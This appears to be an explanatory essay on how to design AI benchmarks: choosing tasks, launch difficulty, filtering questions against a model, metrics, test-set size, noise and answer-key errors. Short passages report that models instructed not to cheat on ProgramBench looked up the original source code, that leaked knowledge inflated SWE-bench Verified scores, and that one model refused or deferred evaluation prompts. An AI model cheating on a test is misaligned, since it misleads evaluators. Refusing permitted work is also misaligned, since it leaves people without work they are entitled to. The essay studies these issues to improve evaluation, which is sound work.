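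One objection to choosing tasks that researchers already care about is that it favours whatever is fashionable. Dehghani and colleagues argue that a new method has to win a "benchmark lottery", because even a good method will look weak if it does not suit the tasks that the community happens to have made standard. They ranked about 55 language models on each of the 70 possible sets of four tasks from SuperGLUE's eight, and got six different winners and nearly 60 different top threes. They also compared 32 image models on the 19 tasks of VTAB, a vision benchmark. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between a single task and the overall score was about 0.60, so a typical task reverses the overall order of roughly one pair of models in five. Some of this variation is probably noise, because leading models often have similar scores and the counts of different rankings do not account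 for margins of error. Still, a seemingly innocuous choice of tasks can determine which line of research appears to be ahead.

GLUE shows how such a choice becomes entrenched. Dehghani and colleagues checked the papers on improving pretrained language models that had more than 500 citations, and all of them used GLUE. Reviewers commonly object when a familiar benchmark is missing, so authors learn to include it. Yet seven of GLUE's eight tasks require a model to relate two or more pieces of text, which suits Transformers particularly well. Dehghani and colleagues think equally plausible tasks might have encouraged other designs. GLUE also shows a limit of Wei's test. Although anyone can grasp what "language understanding" means, it is unclear how much of it GLUE measured.

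Ruder would instead start from how a technology is used in practice. He points out that a popular benchmark of film reviews contains only strongly positive and strongly negative reviews, in equal numbers, a mix that a company would not find among its customers' comments. Such a mismatch gives a benchmark builder a reason to change the standard version of a task while keeping a subject that people care about.

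Having no standard task is hardly better. In research on recommender systems, which suggest products or films to users, Dehghani and colleagues found that papers split the same popular datasets differently and report different metrics. In one case, changing the metric reversed the ranking of the methods. Researchers can therefore choose the setup that makes their own system look best, perhaps without realising it.

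Dehghani and colleagues therefore want to keep shared benchmarks but reduce their influence on what gets published. They propose common guidelines for benchmark builders, beginning with a clear definition of the problem, and instructions for users that standardize the evaluation setup. They also suggest that reviewers treat a benchmark score as a sanity check and not reject a fundamentally new approach because it scores below the best existing result. This would help unfashionable methods more than unfashionable benchmarks, since researchers would still need a reason to use an unfamiliar benchmark.

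They also favour "living" benchmarks, whose maintainers add tasks, retire old data and correct mistakes. This would let a benchmark keep up with the field's changing understanding of the problem, but Hendrycks and Woodside consider frequent updates counterproductive because scores should remain comparable over time. Maintainers can make scores more comparable by numbering the versions and rerunning a few old systems on each new one, though this takes more work.

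## Setting the difficulty for current models

Researchers will do little work on a task, even one they care about, if current models already do it well or cannot do it at all. In their Center for AI Safety guide, Hendrycks and Woodside advise builders to design the measure so that scores look low, because researchers who see a score of 90% will assume the problem is nearly solved. They suggest focusing on the parts that are hardest for current systems and removing the parts those systems already solve.

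Scores on SWE-bench Verified are now too high to separate the top models reliably. Vals AI's *Archived Benchmark* (2026) lists the top three scores on 1 September 2026 as 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2%. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, first and third place are four tasks apart, which could easily be chance. Vals AI now keeps the results in an archive.

Scores near zero cause a different problem, a lack of feedback. Suppose a benchmark has 200 tasks and a model has a 0.1% chance of solving each. If a researcher finds a method that triples this chance to 0.3%, the model will still solve nothing in 55% of runs, so the researcher often cannot tell the method from one that does nothing. If the model had started at 20%, tripling its chances would have raised the number of solved tasks from about 40 to about 120.

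### Measuring the room for improvement

Raw scores are a poor guide to how much room is left, because benchmarks have different floors. It is better to express headroom as a share of the range from floor to ceiling:

share of range left = (ceiling − best score) / (ceiling − floor)

For example, GPQA Diamond's questions have four options, so its floor is 25%. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-4's 38.8% as the best score in the launch paper. That left (100 − 38.8) / (100 − 25), or 82%, of the range between the floor and a ceiling of 100%. With a floor of zero, the same score would have left only 61%.

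A ceiling below 100% matters little when a benchmark launches but a great deal as scores approach it. If a tenth of GPQA Diamond's answer key were wrong (an invented figure), the share left to gain at launch would have been 79% instead of 82%. At the later top score of 87.7%, the same errors would cut it from 16% to under 4%.

The table applies the formula to five benchmarks, assuming a ceiling of 100% for each. The figures for MATH and GPQA Diamond come from Akhtar and colleagues and stop at models from 2025, so current scores may be higher. Both scores for FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, come from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). The launch score for ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, comes from the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026, revised in April), and the later score comes from *OpenAI's GPT-6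 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), also by the foundation. ProgramBench, in which models must rebuild whole programs, is discussed below.

| Benchmark | Launch | Best score at launch | Floor | Later top score | Range left at launch | Range left later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | March 2021 | 6.9% (GPT-2) | about 0% | 99.2% (o3, 2025), on a 500-problem subset | 93% | 1% |
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | 38.8% (GPT-4) | 25% | 87.7% (Grok 4, 2025) | 82% | 16% |
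| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | about 5% | about 0% | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026), on a corrected set | 95% | 2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | about 0% | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | 99.5% | 37% |
| ProgramBench | May 2026 | 0% (nine models) | 0% | 0.5% (GPT-5.5, 13 May 2026) | 100% | 99.5% |

A low launch score can come from a weak harness as well as from a hard task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation confirmed for a harness with context-management features that OpenAI had designed. The 62.7% in the table comes from the foundation's standard harness on the same day.

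Mistakes in the questions or answers can also make a benchmark look harder than it is. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (Epoch AI, June 2026) corrected errors affecting 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and the Tier 4 set shrank from 50 problems to 43. Some of the apparent room for improvement at launch may therefore have been impossible to reach. Very hard questions are especially prone to such errors because few people can check the answers.

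Hendrycks and Woodside recommend publishing human and random scores beside model scores to help newcomers interpret the numbers. These comparisons are especially useful when models score near zero at launch. People can solve all of ARC-AGI-3's environments, so a model's score of 0.5% reflects a weakness of the model rather than an impossible task.

### Launching at zero

ProgramBench, which Press co-authored, comes close to his ideal of a −200% launch score. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) took 200 open-source programs and removed the source code. A model gets only the runnable program and its documentation, and must write new code that behaves the same way, in any programming language and without internet access. Hidden tests, 770 in the median task, compare the outputs of the two programs. A task counts as resolved only if the new program passes every test, and none of the nine models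 in the launch paper of 6 May 2026 resolved any task.

Part of this difficulty comes from the all-or-nothing scoring rule. A program with an independent 99.9% chance of passing each of 770 tests would pass all of them only 46% of the time. Real test results are not independent, since one bug can cause many failures, but the rule still puts the score well below the share of behaviour that a model gets right.

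Yang and colleagues therefore reported how often a model passed at least 95% of a task's tests. Claude Opus 4.7 did so on 3.0% of tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 on 2.5%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 1.6%, and the other six models on none. This secondary score separated a few models that were tied on the main one, but it did not help anyone working with the weaker six. The percentage of tests passed does separate weaker models, but Yang and colleagues warn that it is useful only for comparing models, because a single failed test can reveal a fundamental flaw.

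About a week after the launch, Lieret (2026) announced that GPT-5.5 had become the first model to solve a task. The task was cmatrix, a small program that plays an animation in a terminal window. On 13 May, Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, reported that GPT-5.5 had resolved one of the 200 tasks (0.5%) and almost resolved 27 (13.5%). Claude Opus 4.7 had almost resolved six (3.0%).

Testing a different model, GPT-5.5, was enough to raise the score above the floor. It was not among the nine models in the launch paper, so the gain did not come from a week's work on the benchmark. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose more slowly but much further. The best score went from 0.5% at launch to 30.2% in July, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026), and to 62.7% in September. Researchers who considered the benchmark hopeless for current methods in March would have had to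 reconsider by July.

A launch score near zero therefore probably deters companies less than it used to, at least those that release new models every few months. They can wait for the next model and then announce a large gain. A university group testing a new prompting method on a small model cannot do this, and still needs a benchmark on which its work can raise the score. The examples are also subject to selection bias. ProgramBench and ARC-AGI-3 were prominent from the start, and a benchmark that launched at 0% and was then forgotten would not appear in a list of rapid gains.

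The main weakness of a 0% launch score is that researchers cannot tell from it whether the first solved task is a week or ten years away. A secondary score for near misses gives some indication, as does a wide range of difficulty within the benchmark. ProgramBench's original programs run from 212 lines of code to about 2.7 million, with a median of 8,635, and models did consistently better on simple command-line tools than on large systems such as the video software FFmpeg. Including some small tasks alongside large ones gives users a chance of early progress while preserving headroom.

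John Yang, who co-created SWE-bench and ProgramBench, considers scepticism about hard benchmarks healthy. In Snorkel AI's podcast interview *Benchtalks #2*, he recalls that some people thought SWE-bench looked impossible when it came out, and that he heard similar comments about ProgramBench. SWE-bench later found users, but scepticism is a poor predictor of success, since people presumably also doubt benchmarks that never attract users.

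Plenty of headroom doesn't guarantee users either. Another of Yang's benchmarks, CodeClash, has programs written by different models compete. He says that it handles saturation somewhat better than ProgramBench because it is open-ended, but that fewer people have adopted it.

A model's score doesn't measure a benchmark's difficulty if the model refuses some of the tasks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how independent testers struggled to evaluate Claude Fable 5, which refused some prompts or passed them to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. A chart in the article shows a 100% fallback rate on ProgramBench. A low ProgramBench score reported for Fable 5 would therefore be weak evidence of how hard the benchmark is for that model.

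### Filtering questions against a model

A benchmark builder can get a launch score of 0% without writing harder questions, by running a strong model on a draft and deleting every question it answers correctly. This takes the advice to remove solved parts to its extreme. Goel uses this example to show why minimising launch scores can mislead.

Suppose that a draft benchmark has 1,000 questions and a leading model answers 700 correctly. The builder keeps only the other 300, so the model scores 0% on the published version. A second model would also have scored 70% on the draft. If every question is equally hard and the two models' errors are independent, the second model has a 70% chance of answering each remaining question correctly, for an expected total of 210 out of 300. The best score would then rise from 0% to about 70%, even though the second model is no better than the first.

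Goel states that these assumptions do not hold in practice. Some questions are harder than others for every model, so models tend to fail on the same ones. Models also learn from much of the same text and use similar designs, so they have similar gaps in knowledge. If the second model failed on exactly the same questions as the first, it would score 0% on the filtered benchmark.

Most cases fall between these extremes. Suppose that each model has a 90% chance of answering each of 600 easy questions correctly and a 40% chance on each of 400 hard ones. The first model still gets 700 right on average. The 300 it misses consist of 60 easy questions, missed by chance, and 240 hard ones. The second model should answer about 54 of those easy questions and 96 of the hard ones correctly, for a score of 50%.

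On Senior SWE-Bench, a programming benchmark, the errors of three models overlapped more than they would by chance, but not completely. Snorkel AI (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each solved 33 tasks, or 34.7%, which implies 95 tasks in total. All three models solved 13 of the tasks, and at least one model solved 55. If their successes were independent, all three would be expected to solve about 4 tasks, and at least one to solve about 69. If their successes overlapped completely, both numbers would be 33.

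Suppose the builder had deleted the 33 tasks that one of the three models solved. Each of the other two would have solved 14 of the remaining 62 tasks, or 23%, averaged over the choice of model used as the filter. If the models' errors were independent, the figure would have been 35%, so correlated errors reduce the jump but leave a good part of it. These are three models on one small benchmark, so the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere.

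Filtering also concentrates mistakes in the answer key. If 30 of the original 1,000 answers are wrong, a good model will be marked wrong on nearly all of those questions, and the builder will keep them. Wrong answers then make up about 10% of the remaining 300 questions, up from 3% of the draft, and the highest score a model can get by answering correctly falls from 97% to about 90%. A builder who filters should check the surviving questions much more carefully than the draft.

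Running the filtering model again on the surviving questions is also worthwhile. If its answers vary from run to run, some of its failures were bad luck, and its second score shows how many. A builder with access to another model of similar strength should test that model too, and report both scores at launch. The benchmark will look less dramatic than it would at 0%, but the first reported gain is more likely to be real.

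### Low scores under optimisation

Goel instead proposes minimising the score that people can reach once they try to raise it. He asks builders to imagine training a model on many similar examples until it scores 90%, then to consider what it would have learned and what it still could not do. If the model could reach 90% without the intended ability, the benchmark has a shortcut, and scores at launch may be low only because nobody has used it yet.

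Builders can test whether a system can answer items without the information they are meant to require. Goel and his collaborators trained a simple classifier on the answer options of popular multiple-choice benchmarks, without showing it the questions. Its accuracy gave a minimum estimate of how many items a system could answer from the options alone, for example by spotting the odd one out. Goel also reports that a system can answer at least half of MMMU Pro, a test of understanding images and text together, without seeing the images. Other checks take less work. A builder can optimise the prompt, ask specialists for easier ways to raise the score, or give the data and code to a programming agent and ask it to find exploits.

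ProgramBench took a similar step by blocking internet access. In one experiment, it gave models access but told them not to cheat. Language-model judges flagged between 20% and 36% of tasks for the three stronger models tested, mostly because the models had looked up the original source code. The nine judges disagreed with one another on 40% to 57% of these models' tasks, so ProgramBench could not simply disqualify cheating runs. If it had allowed internet access, scores could have risen quickly for reasons unrelated to designing software.

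PostTrainBench shows that thinking about how to optimise for a hard task can change how we interpret it. The benchmark gives an AI agent ten hours on one graphics processor to improve small language models, as a test of progress towards self-improving AI. Goel points out that the most promising approach is to train the small model on published reasoning from a stronger one, so success depends heavily on finding the latest strong model whose reasoning is available. The developers of the most advanced models can't use that approach, because they have no stronger model to copy.

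Goel's rule needs a qualification, because a low score under optimisation is not always good. If a benchmark's answer key were chosen at random, scores would stay at chance however hard people worked on it, unless they had the key. A builder should want a score that the intended ability can raise but shortcuts cannot. Goel's question about what a trained model would have learned addresses the shortcuts. To check that the ability raises the score, the builder needs evidence that a human expert or a better system with that ability scores well.

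Goel and Press disagree less than they seem to. Goel does not object to very hard benchmarks, and both warn about shortcuts. They differ mainly on what a team should prioritise before release, when time is limited and a launch score of 0% is the easiest result to publicise.

Filtering may even increase uptake at first. If scores jump from 0% to 30% with the next model, researchers get the visible gain they want, whether or not models have improved. But Goel worries that if many builders filter, people will eventually stop taking large benchmark gains seriously because the gains do not match their own experience with the models. That would hurt careful builders too, so an individual builder has less reason to avoid filtering than the field as a whole.

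### How long the headroom lasts

The largest study cited here of what happens to benchmarks after launch is by Akhtar and colleagues. They found 190 benchmarks mentioned in 61 reports that major model developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept the text-based ones that appeared in at least five reports and had usable leaderboards, then added others to fill gaps, for example in languages other than English. The final sample had 60 benchmarks, and 23 researchers recorded their properties.

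The study measures how tightly the top five scores cluster. It takes the gap between the first and fifth scores, s₁ and s₅, and divides it by the standard error of that gap:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / standard error

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the five scores are identical and approaches 0 as they spread out. On the 500-problem version of MATH, the top five scores ranged from 98.2% to 99.2%. Akhtar and colleagues put the standard error at 3.4 points, so R is 0.30 and the index is 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very difficult questions, the top five scores in the same data spanned 11.4 points, and the index was 0.22.

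The standard error of 3.4 points is much larger than usual because the study replaces the number of questions with its square root to keep a few huge benchmarks from dominating the results. With all 500 questions counted, the standard error for MATH would be 0.7 points and the index would fall to 0.14, which the study classes as low saturation. The ranking of benchmarks is more robust than their saturation categories. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions, the rank correlation with the original index was 0.92, but only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same category.

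The index also does not measure whether scores are near the ceiling. LiveBench received 0.99 although its best models scored only about 79%, a result Akhtar and colleagues describe as stagnation. ProgramBench would have received the maximum of 1 on its launch day, because its top five models all scored 0%. The index cannot distinguish a benchmark at the floor from one at the ceiling, since neither separates the leading models.

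Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, the study's threshold for high saturation. The share was 42.9% among those released in the previous 24 months and 54.5% among those older than 60 months, but the trend was not statistically significant. Akhtar and colleagues also fitted a Bayesian regression to all the properties together, and age and test-set size had the most consistent associations with saturation. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, and those with larger test sets less so.

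The finding on size is partly built into the formula, because a larger test set reduces the standard error. If the MATH subset had 8,000 problems and the same scores, its index would drop from 0.92 to 0.71. The lower index reflects a real advantage, since more questions make small differences easier to detect, but it is not evidence that models take longer to master large benchmarks. The regression's close fit (R² of 0.88) may be partly overfitting, because it includes many properties and only 60 benchmarks.

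Akhtar and colleagues attribute the role of age in saturation to repeated optimisation against a fixed target, but acknowledge that they cannot identify the cause. General progress is an equally simple explanation. Models in 2025 were better at most things than models in 2021, so an older benchmark would have become easier even if nobody had worked on it. After the researchers controlled for age, neither a benchmark's citations nor its appearances in developers' reports were significantly associated with saturation. There is therefore little sign that popularity speeds up saturation, though the sample contains few truly unpopular benchmarks.

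Akhtar and colleagues found no reliable association between keeping a test set private and saturation, and they advise builders not to rely on secrecy alone. But only four of the 60 benchmarks had private test sets. Even if secrecy halved the rate of saturation, the expected number of saturated benchmarks among those four would fall by only about one, so the study could easily have missed a large effect. Secrecy may also protect against contamination without delaying saturation, because scores can also rise when models become more capable.

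The regression does not show whether benchmarks with low launch scores last longer. The researchers recorded the best score in each launch paper, but they do not list it among the properties in the regression. A useful next step would be to include that score, along with whether the builders filtered their questions against a model. If Goel is right, filtered benchmarks should lose their headroom faster than unfiltered ones with the same launch score.

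## Choosing a metric and a test set that show small gains

Headroom helps researchers only if they can tell when a new method has used some of it. In their Center for AI Safety guide, Hendrycks and Woodside call clear evaluation perhaps the most important quality of a benchmark. They advise builders to use the field's standard metric unless they have a very good reason not to. Their example of a poor choice is cross-entropy loss, which measures how little probability a model gives to the correct answer, since hardly anyone would know what a loss of 1.8 means.

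Accuracy has an obvious ceiling, which helps because researchers worry that no improvement is left when a metric lacks one. The most common choice is exact matching, which counts an answer as correct only if it equals the reference answer. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) found it in 81.3% of the 445 language model benchmarks it reviewed.

Ott and colleagues point out that the floor of an unbalanced test depends on the data. If 90% of the tickets in a benchmark are valid, a program that always answers "valid" scores 90%. A builder should publish that score, because otherwise a model that scores 92% will look impressive.

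### One number or several

Hendrycks and Woodside want builders to describe performance with as few numbers as possible. They think it is a very bad idea to resist averaging across a benchmark's categories, as some researchers instinctively do, because people are much more likely to use a benchmark with a single score. Wei cannot think of any great benchmark without one. He calls the first version of HELM a great effort but says it had far too many metrics and subsets.

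*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM; Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, tested 30 models on 16 core scenarios, such as answering questions about a story. To avoid neglecting qualities other than accuracy, it also measured calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. It covered 98 of the 112 possible pairings of the seven metrics with the 16 scenarios.

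The extra metrics were partly redundant, since accuracy, robustness and fairness tended to rise and fall together. But they also showed problems that were not visible from accuracy alone. The model TNLG v2 had the third-highest accuracy on a story comprehension test, at 72.6%. Its score fell to 38.9% when the researchers altered the text in ways that should not matter, such as adding typos.

According to *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023), HELM ranked models by a headline number, the mean win rate, which comes from comparing the models with one another on each core scenario. The mean win rate lacks some of the properties that Hendrycks and Woodside ask for. Suppose model A beats model B on one scenario and loses to it on another, so both have a win rate of 50%. A third model is then added, and it places between them on the first scenario and last on the second. A now wins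 75% of its comparisons and B still wins 50%, although neither model has changed. A model could also win every comparison with an accuracy of 30%, so the win rate doesn't show how much room is left for improvement.

HELM's creators later released simpler versions. *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) is a lightweight benchmark released a year after the original. *HELM Capabilities* (Stanford CRFM, 2025) uses a curated set of scenarios, and *HELM Arabic* (Stanford CRFM, 2025) gives each model a mean score. These changes fit Wei's diagnosis, but they do not show that the number of metrics put users off. The expense may have mattered as much, since evaluating the original 30 models cost $38,001 in commercial fees and took about 19,500 GPU hours.

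Several metrics can reveal results that an average hides. Suppose the timetable benchmark has 700 questions about finding a train and 300 about rebooking after a cancellation.

| Model | Finding a train | Rebooking | Average over all questions | Average of the two categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 81.0% | 75.0% |
| B | 80% | 74% | 78.2% | 77.0% |

Model A ranks first if every question counts equally, but model B overtakes it if every category counts equally, or whenever finding a train gets less than 58% of the weight. The data don't determine the right weight. A passenger stranded by a cancellation, for example, would care only about the second column.

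Such cases support Ott and colleagues' advice against relying on a single metric. Bean and colleagues also advise benchmark builders to measure the components of an ability separately. Builders can still report one headline score if they set its formula in advance, explain the weights, and publish the category scores beside it. Without an official formula, each developer can choose the average that favours its own model.

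### How many questions are enough

Wei sets a minimum of 1,000 examples, while Hendrycks and Woodside think it usually takes a few thousand to reliably detect a one-point improvement. One can check both figures with basic statistics.

If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

At 50% accuracy on 1,000 questions, the standard error is √(0.25 / 1,000), or 1.6 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 3.1 points in each direction.

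Comparing two models adds a second source of error. Suppose each model answers its own random sample of n questions. The variances (squared standard errors) add up, so near 50% accuracy the standard error of the gap is √(0.5 / n). A gap is significant at the 95% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors, so for a gap of one point

n = 1.96² × 0.5 / 0.01² ≈ 19,200 questions per model.

Both models usually answer the same questions, which helps a great deal. A question that both get right, or both get wrong, has no effect on the gap. Let d be the share of questions on which exactly one model is right. Each question then adds +1, −1 or 0 to the difference, with a variance of d minus the square of the gap. The square is tiny here, so

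n = 1.96² × d / 0.01².

This gives about 1,900 questions if the models disagree on 5% of them, and about 3,800 if they disagree on 10%. In the first case, the models disagree on only 95 questions. With a one-point gap, the better model alone is right on 57 of these, and the other alone is right on 38.

At these sizes, an observed gap of one point is significant, but the benchmark will miss a true gap of one point about half the time, because the observed gap will be smaller than the true one. To detect the gap in 80% of experiments (80% power), a builder has to replace 1.96 with 1.96 + 0.84, which roughly doubles the number of questions.

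| Comparison | Questions for a one-point gap to be significant | Questions for 80% power | Gap that 1,000 questions detect with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate samples, 50% accuracy | 19,200 | 39,200 | 6.3 points |
| Same questions, 29% disagreement | 11,300 | 23,100 | 4.8 points |
| Same questions, 10% disagreement | 3,800 | 7,800 | 2.8 points |
| Same questions, 5% disagreement | 1,900 | 3,900 | 2.0 points |

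The 29% comes from the published overlaps between three leading models on Senior SWE-Bench, which imply that pairs of these models disagreed on 28 of the 95 tasks on average. This small sample suggests that disagreement of 5% or 10% is more typical of two versions of one system, or of systems near the maximum score, than of rival models with mid-range scores. A few thousand tasks are therefore enough to detect a one-point gain only in favourable cases, and 1,000 tasks are better suited to detecting gains of two to five points.

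Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, also recommends at least 1,000 questions, based on an example in which 969 are enough to detect a three-point gap with 80% power. The example mistakenly uses a variance of 1/9. The stated correlation between the models gives 1/12, which lowers the number needed to about 730. The example also assumes that the researcher knows each model's exact probability of answering each question correctly. If each model instead gives one randomly sampled answer, marked right or wrong, and the other assumptions stay the same, the researcher needs about 3,600 questions.

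Related questions also add less precision than independent ones. DROP, a test of reading comprehension, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions wrong. Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error, which makes DROP about as precise as a test with 1,000 independent questions. The 2,500 questions in Wei's MGSM are 250 problems in several languages, and are about as precise as 700 independent questions.

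Some ways to gain precision take less work than writing more questions. A builder can publish every model's answer to every question, as HELM does, so that readers can calculate how often two models disagreed. They can't calculate this from two published averages, even if both models took the same test. Researchers can also ask each question several times and average the results. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that randomness in a model's answers typically adds more noise than the choice of questions. In Miller's example, asking twice cuts the variance of a model's score by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half, though each repetition requires another run.

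HumanEval shows that a benchmark can succeed with far fewer than 1,000 questions. It is one of Wei's five main examples of success, yet it has only 164 problems and a standard error of about 4 points at 50% accuracy. The number of questions needed to detect a gain falls with the square of the gain, so a ten-point gain needs a hundredth as many questions as a one-point gain. A small test set is therefore only a minor handicap while each new model brings a large jump, but a serious handicap as progress slows.

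When the best models score close to 100%, detecting further gains takes a very large test set. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* treats detecting a one-point gain as a reasonable target when the best models score 90%. At 98%, the target shrinks to 0.1 points, which the paper says can take more than 100,000 examples and cost over $1 million. By the formula above, detecting a 0.1-point gap with 80% power takes about 157,000 questions if the two models disagree on 2% of them. Most builders would do better to spend the money on a harder benchmark.

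Many researchers do not check whether a gap is significant. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. *evalci* (2026) re-analysed a public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Published error bars may also be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If researchers rarely test for significance, a small test set probably deters fewer of them than the formulas imply.

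### Noise that developers notice

Wei's own objection to small test sets is more practical. Developers often run a benchmark repeatedly while training a model, and they dislike one whose score fluctuates wildly between checkpoints (saved copies of the model).

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, measured this on 30 benchmarks with 465 open-weight models (one version of the abstract says 375). They defined

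signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score

across models trained with similar amounts of computing, and

noise = standard deviation of one model's scores over its last checkpoints / mean of those scores.

Suppose models score between 40% and 50%, with a mean of 45%. The signal is then 0.22. If a model's last checkpoints vary around 45% with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, the noise is 0.02 and the signal-to-noise ratio is 11.

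Heineman and colleagues tested this ratio on a decision that developers often face, how to choose training data for a large model. Developers train a small model on each candidate dataset and pick the dataset whose model scores best. Using models trained on 25 datasets, the researchers checked how often the small models ranked a pair of datasets in the same order as models with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Across benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with this agreement and accounted for about 63% of the variation. Signal alone and noise alone predicted the agreement poorly.

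More questions did not always help. Sixteen of MMLU's subtasks had a higher ratio than the whole benchmark and predicted the large models' order 2.6 percentage points more often. Six subtasks of a benchmark generated with AutoBencher gave a gain of 5 points. Some subtasks will look good by luck, so a builder who selects them this way should check them on models not used in the selection.

Heineman and colleagues suspect that a low ratio can be a sign of poor questions, but the evidence is weak. Of the 20 MMLU subtasks with errors in at least 5% of their questions, ten were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. MMLU has 57 subtasks, so chance alone would produce an overlap of about seven. A low ratio is at most a reason to inspect a subtask.

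Changing the metric had a much larger effect. Bits-per-byte measures how much probability a model assigns to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. On a version of MATH, replacing exact matching with bits-per-byte raised the ratio from 1.9 to 88.6. The rate at which small models predicted the large models' order rose from 51%, about chance, to 90%. The small models solved almost none of the problems, so exact matching left little to compare, while bits-per-byte could still measure increases in the probability they assigned to correct answers. Small models' predictions of the order improved on 90% of the benchmarks.

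Bits-per-byte is useful to developers choosing between datasets, who need a sensitive measurement and don't have to explain it to anyone. Readers of a model announcement need a number they understand, so the advice against cross-entropy loss, a closely related metric, still applies there. A benchmark builder can make accuracy the headline metric and also release reference answers and code for bits-per-byte. Bits-per-byte can only be computed for models whose probabilities are accessible, and a model that gives a high probability to a correct solution may still fail to produce one.

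A benchmark can become popular without a high ratio on small models. GSM8K had a ratio of just 1.2 with its usual metric, yet Wei says that every paper on step-by-step reasoning uses it. Those papers mostly study larger models that can solve its problems.

### Errors in the answer key

Adding questions reduces random noise but does not correct errors in the answer key. Wei used Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with reference answers, for a long time. He stopped when GPT-4 became so accurate that, when its answer was marked wrong, the reference answer was more likely to be at fault.

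The same answer key can be acceptable for testing weak models but useless for strong ones. Suppose 5% of the reference answers are wrong, and a model never matches them. If the model gets 60% of the other questions right, the wrong reference answers account for about one in nine of its apparent errors. If it gets 95% right, they account for just over half. This may explain why researchers kept using MMLU despite its many faulty questions, at least while models were far from its ceiling.

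Wei warns that people who look into why their model lost a point and disagree with the grading may give up on the benchmark immediately. He therefore thinks it is worth spending time on the program that extracts answers from a model's output, and on the grading prompt if a language model grades the answers.

SWE-bench Verified shows how hard such errors are to find in advance. OpenAI created it to repair SWE-bench and hired nearly a hundred software engineers for the work. Three of them reviewed each problem independently, and OpenAI kept 500 that seemed fair. In February 2026, the company announced that many of these were faulty too. Two of its staff explained the new audit in Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*.

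Engineers re-examined 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model could not solve reliably. In 49 of them, the tests were so narrow that they rejected working solutions, for example because a function had a reasonable name but not the one the tests required. In another 26, the tests required features missing from the problem description. Together these are 75 problems, or 54%. The Decoder, in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, gives OpenAI's total for faulty problems as at least 59.4%, or 82 problems, so about seven presumably had other faults.

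The 138 problems were unusually hard for models, so this percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 faulty problems are 16% of the 500. A system that failed all of them and solved everything else would score about 84%, and the best reported scores have since reached 97%. Leaked knowledge is the likelier explanation for much of the difference, though some models may have guessed the expected names. In one case, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that a later version of the software had a particular argument, which the tests required but the task description omitted.

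OpenAI researcher Olivia Watkins said that faults are much easier to find by comparing the tests with a capable model's best attempt than by reading a problem in the abstract. Even after a careful review before release, a builder should therefore have money set aside for a second review, to be done once models are good enough to expose the remaining errors.

OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro, partly because of a contamination check. OpenAI had an AI agent question models to find out whether they had seen the problems before. Models from several companies reproduced the reference solutions for SWE-bench Verified, while the agent found only slight signs that a couple of models knew one or two of the source repositories for SWE-bench Pro. This is good evidence that SWE-bench Pro was less contaminated, but it does not show that its tests are fair.

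### When to repair a benchmark

Hendrycks and Woodside want builders to design benchmarks that never need updating, so that scores stay comparable. Epoch AI's corrections to FrontierMath and the experience with SWE-bench Verified both suggest that few builders will manage this, even with a large budget.

Leaving errors in a benchmark also damages comparisons. Scores on the uncorrected FrontierMath could be compared with one another, but they partly measured agreement with wrong answers. The correction cannot explain the large rise in the best Tier 4 score since launch. But if one model scored two points higher on the new version than another did on the old, nobody could tell which model was better.

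Repairs are less disruptive if the builder has kept every model's answers. Correcting 30 wrong reference answers in the timetable benchmark raises its ceiling by three points, which is more than the gaps between many leading models. The builder can grade the stored answers against the new key and publish revised scores for all earlier models without rerunning them. Faulty software tests can be fixed the same way if the builder has kept the models' code. New runs are needed only if the wording of a question changes.

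Correcting errors is different from adding harder questions to postpone saturation. Ott and colleagues suggest such "living benchmarks" but are unsure whether these are practical enough for wide use. New questions change what a score means, and regrading old answers can't update earlier scores because the models never saw the new questions. A reasonable compromise is to correct errors in occasional, numbered batches and release harder questions as a separate benchmark.

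### Whether the score measures the right thing

A benchmark can fail to measure the ability it is named after even if it has a familiar metric, thousands of questions and an answer key with no errors. Advice to favour clear scoring may make this worse, because the easiest things to score are not always the most important.

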